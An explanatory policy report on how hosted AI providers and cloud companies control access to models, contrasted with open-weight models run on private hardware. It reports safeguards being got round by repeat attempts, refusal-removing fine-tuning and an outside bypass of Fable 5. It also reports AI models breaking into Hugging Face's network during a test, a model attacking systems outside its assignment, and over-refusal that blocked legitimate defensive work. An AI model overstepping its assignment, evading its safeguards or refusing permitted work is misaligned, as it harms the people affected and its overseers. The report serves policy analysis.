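# API gatekeeping and cloud know-your-customer rules when capable AI models run on local hardware

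## Where AI models run and who can control their use

A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers decides who may use it and for what purpose. This control is called API gatekeeping because customers' software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud computing companies, which rent out the machines that much of AI runs on, to verify who their customers are and judge the risk of serving them, much as banks do under money-laundering law. Both measures rest on the assumption that anyone who wants to misuse a capable model must use someone else's computers. But some capable models now run on computers that users own, where neither the developer nor a cloud company has a natural point at which to intervene.

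### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes these numbers, called weights or parameters, as the values a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, cut into small units called tokens, and adjusts the weights until the outputs meet the objective. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips. During inference, which happens every time somebody uses the model, a computer reads the finished weights and calculates an answer one token at a time.

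A model's weights are a file, and whoever holds the file can copy, run and alter it. Altering a model costs little compared with training it from scratch. A user can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, to improve its Estonian or to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A user can also quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in less memory, though this reduces quality somewhat.

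Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves or share them with a few chosen hosts, so everyone else uses the models over a network. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the usual sense, since the developer may keep the training data and code secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

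### One request, three routes

Suppose a user asks Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, to find a memory-safety bug in a network program written in C and to write code that triggers it. Security staff routinely do this to their own software, and intruders do it to other people's. The model is well suited to the task. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that it scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching such bugs, and that some customers already use it to look for ways into their own applications. It is also a convenient example because access to it has changed. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, outsiders could reach the model only through Mistral's own interface from 6 October 2026 until the company published the weights on 29 October.

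**The developer's own service.** During those three weeks, each request went from the user's device over the internet to Mistral, with credentials that tied it to an account. Closed models always work this way. The developer can filter the text before the model processes it, check the answer before sending it, store both, and close the account. It can also tighten the filters the next day or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) and user bans as safeguards that work only while somebody controls access to the model.

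The developer often rents its machines from a cloud company, which can see much less of how the model is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for enlisting cloud companies in AI regulation and sets out what they can learn from data they already have. From its billing records and data on how its hardware is running, a cloud company can probably tell training from inference and estimate how much computing a customer has used. To learn finer detail, such as which data a customer trains on, it would need direct access to the customer's code and data. The cloud company's customer is the developer, so the person asking about the C program does not appear in its accounts.

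Once a model's weights are public, another company can run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. That host can read, refuse and log requests and ban users, as Mistral can on its own API, but only for its own customers. A user banned by one host can take the same request to another host running the same model. The protections on the developer's API also don't carry over automatically. Mistral warns that whoever deploys its model must build their own, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

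The developer keeps some influence over hosts through the licence. Mistral requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service to others. The Chinese company Moonshot AI attaches a similar condition to its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only for hosts that take in more than 20 million dollars a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. These commercial terms bind companies that trade openly and have something to lose in court, but they do little about an individual user's request.

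A user can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and install the model weights themselves. The company knows who pays and how heavily the chips are used, and it can end the rental, but it does not normally read the requests sent to the model. Know-your-customer rules mainly target this relationship.

**The user's own machine.** The best-known program for running models locally is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. It loads the weights, manages the memory and does the arithmetic for each token. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, trace its early success to quantization, because storing each weight in 4 bits let a 7-billion-parameter model fit in the ordinary memory that most computer owners already had. Larger models run on servers with other software, and switching from a hosted service to a private copy can be easy. The download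 page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives a one-line command that starts the model as a server on the user's own hardware. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so an application written for the hosted product may need little more than a new address.

On this route, the request about the C program can stay in the building. There is no account to close, and the only log is the one the user chooses to keep. How far OpenAI can restrict its US government customers depends on the route they use. In March 2026, the company's agreement with the Department of War gained a clause that keeps the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, off OpenAI's commercial API. But OpenAI had already published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government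 can run those models on classified systems with no outside connection and no usage policy to negotiate.

When a model runs on a private machine, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into its weights. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests across three public tests, the highest figure it knows of for an open model. This is the company's own figure, for an unmodified copy. AISI tested other open-weight models and found their safeguards to be little hindrance. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks, but a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals. Users can often remove refusal training easily by fine-tuning the model.

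The table shows who could act on the request in each case. Companies do not necessarily do everything their position allows.

| | Closed model on the developer's service | Open-weight model on someone else's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Can see, refuse and log the request; can ban the user or withdraw the model | No view of the request unless it is also the host; can bind hosts by licence | No view and no power to cut off; earlier training may still produce a refusal |
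| **Cloud company** | Sees the developer's bills and hardware use; can cut off the developer | As host: can see, refuse, log and ban. As landlord: sees bills and hardware use; can close the account | No part |
| **Operating-system vendor** | Could block the app on the user's device | Could block the app on the user's device | Could block the program that runs the model, on devices where the vendor decides what may be installed |
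| **Download site** | No part | Can log the host's download and remove the file; no view of the request | Can log the user's download and remove the file; no view of the request |
| **Chip maker** | Can decline to sell chips beforehand; no view of the request | Can decline to sell chips beforehand; no view of the request | Can decline to sell chips beforehand; no view of the request |

The right-hand column has few entries, and most concern events before the request. A download site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish most open weights, can take a file down, but NTIA notes that people who already have it can pass it on by other means. Mistral released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. An operating-system vendor has considerable power on a phone whose maker approves every app, but almost none on a server running Linux,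 which its owner can modify freely. Lee and colleagues argue that running models locally shifts control to hardware vendors and to the site where users find, convert and load models. This seems right for ease of use and competition, but it matters less for misuse, because influence over which models are convenient to run doesn't let anyone refuse a particular request.

### Open-weight models come in every size

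"Open-weight" describes who may have a model's file, not what hardware the model needs. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes models ranging from 3 billion parameters, for small devices, to 675 billion, for company servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger still, at 2.8 trillion parameters, yet Moonshot's download page lists it under "Local Apps". According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which is too much for a single computer with consumer graphics cards.

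Mistral Large 4 is smaller but still too large for ordinary home computers. Its mixture-of-experts design splits the model into 128 specialised parts and uses four of them, plus one shared part, at each step, so only about 52 billion of its trillion parameters are active at once. This reduces computation much more than memory use, because the next token may need a different four. The examples on the model card use eight graphics processors, and the quantized version needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-center chips.

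A laptop owner today can run a small model on the laptop or use a large one on a server, and most people choose the server. Lee and colleagues describe cloud APIs as the predominant way language models reach their users. But a business, university or government department can buy its own servers and run a trillion-parameter model on a private cluster, where it is as hidden from outsiders as a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone.

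### What access control takes for granted

The argument for controlling AI through hosts and cloud companies rests on three claims: dangerous capability needs a large model, a large model needs a data center, and data centers belong to a few owners who can check their customers. These claims were reasonable when the policies took shape. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the underlying reasons, which are that large-scale computing is easy to detect and measure, it can be physically withheld, and a handful of firms dominate the supply of chips. But all three claims are empirical, and later evidence can weaken them.

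Rules that count training computation assume that dangerous capability needs a large model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists three developments that weaken the relationship between training computation and ability: using more computing while the model works on a task, embedding the model in software that gives it tools and memory, and compressing models until they run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured. A lower training requirement could make access harder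 to control, but repeated attempts need computing of their own, which could help preserve some control. A model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card would seriously weaken the assumption if it matched, on tests of cyberattack or biological knowledge, a model whose developer had thought it necessary to restrict access.

*Large models need data centers.* Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers train and deploy advanced models in data centers housing tens of thousands of specialised chips. Training a frontier model or serving millions of customers at once does take a vast installation, but running a single copy for one organisation does not. Mistral Large 4, for example, runs on four chips. Someone with one harmful project needs only a single copy. This link weakens as running a copy at a useful speed takes fewer or cheaper chips.

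*Data centers have few owners, who can check their customers.* The companies that Heim and colleagues call hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, own much of the largest capacity. They do not own every machine with four or eight suitable chips, and the smaller the machine needed, the more possible owners there are. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, since customers could otherwise move to a jurisdiction with looser oversight. The day after the Kimi K3.1 Pro release, IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) reported that Huawei already supported the model on its own Ascend systems, so a host would not need American chips to offer it. Sales of capable servers outside the big clouds would be evidence against this claim. So would misuse by customers whose identity the provider had verified, since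 an identity check does not show what a customer will use the machine for.

The chain also depends on an unstated condition, that the dangerous model's weights stay private. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged in 2024 that restricting access to a trained model is much harder than restricting access to chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws a parallel with export controls, which work reasonably well for physical, traceable goods. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. In the company's own tests, the model comes within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming benchmark. It is weaker at attacking software, scoring 74.7 on ExploitBench against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Moonshot says it deliberately removed cybersecurity data from the training. In mid-2026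 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. It calls this interval preparation time, because defenders who have the closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

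## How model providers control access to hosted models

There is time to prepare only while the companies that host closed models can prevent their most dangerous uses. These companies also want to sell the models to millions of other customers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a company could do both, using OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, as an early example.

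### Structured access

AI researchers who worried about misuse had mostly argued about which models, code and findings to publish. Shevlane thought that withholding part of the information works badly for software, because anyone who knows enough to use a model for good ends also knows enough to misuse it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could generate text only if they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had the full model.

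Hosting lets customers use a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. He uses the term "use controls" for rules on who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software, for example by training the model to refuse prohibited requests, or into its procedures, for example by vetting applicants. Use controls last only if users cannot retrain the model, so the simplest way to protect these controls is to keep the weights private.

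Shevlane acknowledged that a developer might build similar protections into a model on the user's own machine, but he thought cloud hosting was far better for this, partly because a host can change its rules after launch. He anticipated the objection that this approach concentrates power in a few companies, and answered that other bodies could decide who gets access or that governments could regulate those decisions.

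### From the usage policy to the ban

A provider's controls begin with a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans its customers from designing, producing or acquiring biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also bans them from modifying biological agents to change how lethal, transmissible or resistant to medical treatment they are. The second rule also covers work that vaccine researchers sometimes do. A written policy does not prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the company grounds to act later.

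Signing up for an ordinary account reveals little about who the customer is. Many of the people Anthropic banned in 2026 were working from countries where it does not offer its service. One account it investigated that year belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks, and their requests arrived under the company's name.

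After a provider admits a customer, classifiers screen each request and answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets these classifiers for cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits (code that uses flaws in a program to break into a system). They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic adds a safety margin by blocking some requests that are probably innocent. Someone who slightly fools the classifier is more likely to end up in this margin than to get anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request.

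Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, Anthropic says that somebody will likely find one eventually.

Classifiers that look at one exchange at a time miss harm that is only visible across many. In April 2026, a China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, and these personalities talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in them indicated that the app had promised its users real people. To find such operations, a provider has to keep records and look for patterns across an account. For this reason,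 Anthropic began requiring that Fable 5 customers' data be kept for 30 days, though it admits that the rule puts it at a disadvantage with customers.

Human reviewers follow up on what the automated systems flag. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, before any answer got through. The applicants wanted to find and combine mutations that would make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the documents named a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and notified other AI companies and government authorities.

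Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous six months. Misuse did not necessarily grow at the same nearly eightfold rate, because the total includes people who broke the regional rules or the terms of service, and a single operator can hold many throwaway accounts.

Anthropic also reports some findings to outside authorities. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child-abuse material. Most came from matching uploaded files against known images, which requires little judgment. For other kinds of misuse, Anthropic decides case by case whether to contact the authorities.

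### Vetted users and the strongest models

A classifier cannot determine whether a request to write an exploit came from a bank's security team or a thief. Providers therefore give some customers more access in return for proof of identity. OpenAI's program for this is Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the program's two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and provides models trained for this work.

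OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. Blue lifts the filters around the model, but the model still refuses because of its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself, and the test provides little information about the everyday defensive work that Blue is for.

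At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed the following access for Daybreak. "Reduced refusals" means that OpenAI lifts some of its usual blocks on cybersecurity work.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
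| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Someone with Blue alone therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. OpenAI sells Astra with standard safeguards to ordinary customers and reserves GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra, for approved ones.

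Applicants to Daybreak describe their organisation, the defensive work they plan and the accounts they will use. OpenAI checks their identity, assesses the risk and asks for legal attestations. Signing a contract or paying does not guarantee access. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login. After approval, the extra abilities stay off until the user turns them on, and customers may not resell them or build them into products for others.

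The checks for GPT-6 Cyber go further. Companies must show that they manage their staff's devices and limit what each person can access. Individual researchers need an invitation and must pass a live identity check and show professional credentials. By default, the API accepts requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also lets some security firms use its restricted models in work for clients, but the clients do not get access themselves.

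Many of the approved users are public bodies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all of which the makers have fixed. Poland's emergency response team found six in a widely used router system and confirmed that the fixes stop the attacks it had observed. These are real gains from giving trusted people more capable tools, though the evidence is OpenAI's own account of its customers.

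Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and as of September 2026 it was available only to a small group of partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for defensive security work under a program called Project Glasswing.

Access tiers are less developed in biology. Anthropic put stronger classifiers on Fable 5 that block a wide range of biological questions, including many that legitimate researchers ask. In September, based partly on findings from its own monitoring, it concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programs. It said that other companies had taken similar steps.

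### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include spying by a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and thefts of customer data by criminals who demanded ransoms. Anthropic also describes five biology cases, which it believes are the first any private company has published on the possible use of its own products for biological weapons.

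The chikungunya platform is one of the five cases. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how dangerous bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher got help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that this help was mostly clerical. In a third, a reseller's customer had the much stronger Opus 5 write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

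The last two researchers worked on animal venoms and redesigned toxins, which could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm, so they mostly let these specialists' work on new compounds through, as intended. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It argues that no classifier can help well-meaning experts in such a field while stopping malicious ones, because their requests rarely show their intent.

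These cases are good evidence that a host can notice things nobody else would. An intelligence agency, for example, would not normally see a grant application before the applicant submits it. The cases also show the limits of bans, and they are credible on this point because Anthropic had no reason to invent its own failures. The people behind the chikungunya platform returned within days of the ban and changed their service to send requests Claude would refuse to another company's less restrictive model.

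The cases are much weaker evidence of how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only people Anthropic had already connected to those institutions. The cases also don't prove that Claude brought anyone closer to a weapon. Anthropic made its own estimate of how valuable Claude's help was, and nobody knows how far the researchers would have got without it.

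Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one company's attempt to copy their abilities. The safeguards may be working, but misusers may instead have chosen less guarded models or escaped the monitoring. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents to protect the scientists. By contrast, after its models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened.

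A provider can cut off further help by banning an account, but the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced. This happened in two of Anthropic's other cases. In Mali, a single subscriber, who probably worked with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system uses a language model running on its own machines to write reports on people. Anthropic banned the account but could not switch off the system. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that work offline.

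### The June 2026 suspension

Shevlane had suggested that governments might regulate decisions about access. In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted access to two models itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an order under export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

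According to Anthropic, the letter did not say what the security concern was. The company later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had found several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. If this is right, the order withheld very little from anyone determined to do harm. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but it named specific models, so others can check its claims.

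Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks routine programming work more often.

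Within hours, the government stopped a model that Anthropic said served hundreds of millions of people. No such order could have recalled a published model. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that developers now need to consider whether they must be able to check their users' nationality.

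Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a process set out in law. In October it circulated a draft bill, summarised in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The judge would have to find an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By Anthropic's description, the June finding would have fallen far short of this threshold. A competing bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government itself the power to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

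### Wrongful bans, refusals and the Hugging Face break-in

Access controls also block people who have done nothing wrong. In the first half of 2026, banned users filed about 398,000 appeals with Anthropic, and the company reversed its decision in about 42,000 cases, or roughly one in ten. This is not the error rate for all bans, because people with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal and some users with a good case probably never do.

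Refusals probably affect more people than wrongful bans. Many security workers have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The clearest example comes from the download site Hugging Face, where an AI system broke into the internal network over a weekend in July 2026, stole credentials and moved from one group of machines to the next. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

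Hugging Face's staff wanted a language model to analyze the attack quickly, which meant giving it large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later reported that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the staff did not have to send the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials it contained, to another company.

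The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing internally. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account, and suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Checks on customers could not have stopped the attack, since no customer was involved, but they did slow Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it shared its findings with the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run on their own servers.

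Two weeks before the break-in, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate legitimate users. It accepted this in order to offer the model's other abilities to everyone, and it promised to reduce false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and it presented Daybreak as the remedy. It also warned that a model with fewer safeguards may exceed its instructions even when the customer is not malicious. In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy systems outside its assignment 49.5% of the time when it had no safety instructions, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber.

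Daybreak should help a team like Hugging Face's, since Blue explicitly covers malware analysis and incident response. But the team would need to apply and be approved before an attack, and Blue alone would not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Some security researchers say these limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers offer special access for defensive research, but that people who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Those researchers can use open-weight models instead.

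## Know-your-customer checks by cloud computing companies

Someone refused by hosted models can download an open-weight model but still needs a machine to run it. Many people would rent one from a cloud company, which could check their identity first. US law already requires banks to identify their customers, including the real owners of any company that opens an account. Banks must also monitor accounts, look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

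### Checking only the largest customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power for AI. One reason was a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting time on them. Another was that the government had no reliable way to learn who was building very capable models. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds because it would push those customers towards other suppliers. Renting also gives regulators more control than exporting, since a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but an exported chip can't be recalled.

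Most customers would never notice the scheme. The checks would start at a set total of computing operations, initially the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training at that scale cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of projects would reach the threshold. A provider can work out the total from the chip-hours it bills. Customers on this scale usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider would often know from the start that the checks would apply. For customers whose use grows gradually, the provider would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

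The provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or hold at least 25% of it), it would record the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. It would compare all this with government registers, ask what the computing was for, and keep a record of whom it had served or turned away.

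The provider would then report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile could include organisations on US sanctions or export-control lists, companies with strong ties to a country of concern, and companies whose funding is unclear. It could also include anyone who asks for far more computing than the current leading models needed. Such a request would warn the government that somebody was attempting a big advance, though it is not a sign of wrongdoing.

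Banking also shows how such rules can be ignored or evaded. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project between accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information about their buyers, though this might need antitrust clearance.

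They left out inference, which they suggested regulators might cover later, and small specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023. A threshold low enough to include every such model would overwhelm the government with information and burden the whole industry, so they thought other safeguards should deal with those risks.

### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

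The US government had begun a different version of the idea two years earlier, aimed at hackers. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify and record who opens accounts. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added reports on foreign customers' use of American clouds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the two in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Chinese competition as a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

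This proposal would cover far more customers than the 2023 scheme. It would apply to every American company that offers basic computing resources, even as a free trial, and to all of their foreign customers, however small. Before opening an account, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity. The provider would also have to log the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes. American customers would be exempt, but the provider would have to make a reasonable effort to confirm that they are American.

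Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The proposal would separately require providers to tell Commerce within 15 days about any deal under which a foreign customer trains, or could train, a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. A provider with a strong program against abuse could win an exemption from the identity checks, but not from these reports. Willful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

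Commerce did not set the number of operations that would make a run reportable. It left the technical conditions to later rules, so a cloud company can't tell from the proposal alone which runs it would have to report.

### US rules in December 2026

Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. In February 2026, an unofficial tracker still listed the proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), without a final version. In June, members of Congress were still trying to order Commerce to write such a rule, which suggests that none was in force.

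Part of the legal basis is also gone. Another executive order revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, according to a presidential notice in the Federal Register (2025). The 2021 order remains in force, and a similar notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks. Commerce could therefore probably still require identity checks, but it would need other authority to require reports on training runs.

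Congress has several related bills. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a draft by Representative Josh Gottheimer, dated 11 January. It would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and to notify the intelligence agencies when an entity linked to certain foreign adversaries uses their services. Its title refers to training AI models, but the duty to verify has no computing threshold and applies whatever the customer is doing. A bipartisan KYC bill backed by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, still had no title or number at the end of June, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*.

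Gottheimer and Moolenaar also introduced a milder bill that month, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Gottheimer said the aim was to stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy".

The Remote Access Security Act has advanced furthest. It would let Commerce apply export controls to the remote use of American technology when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Many people see a gap in Commerce's present authority over cloud access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but a similar proposal died in the Senate in 2024 without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US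 House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The bill does not set out identity checks, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advises companies that they would need to verify customers to comply.

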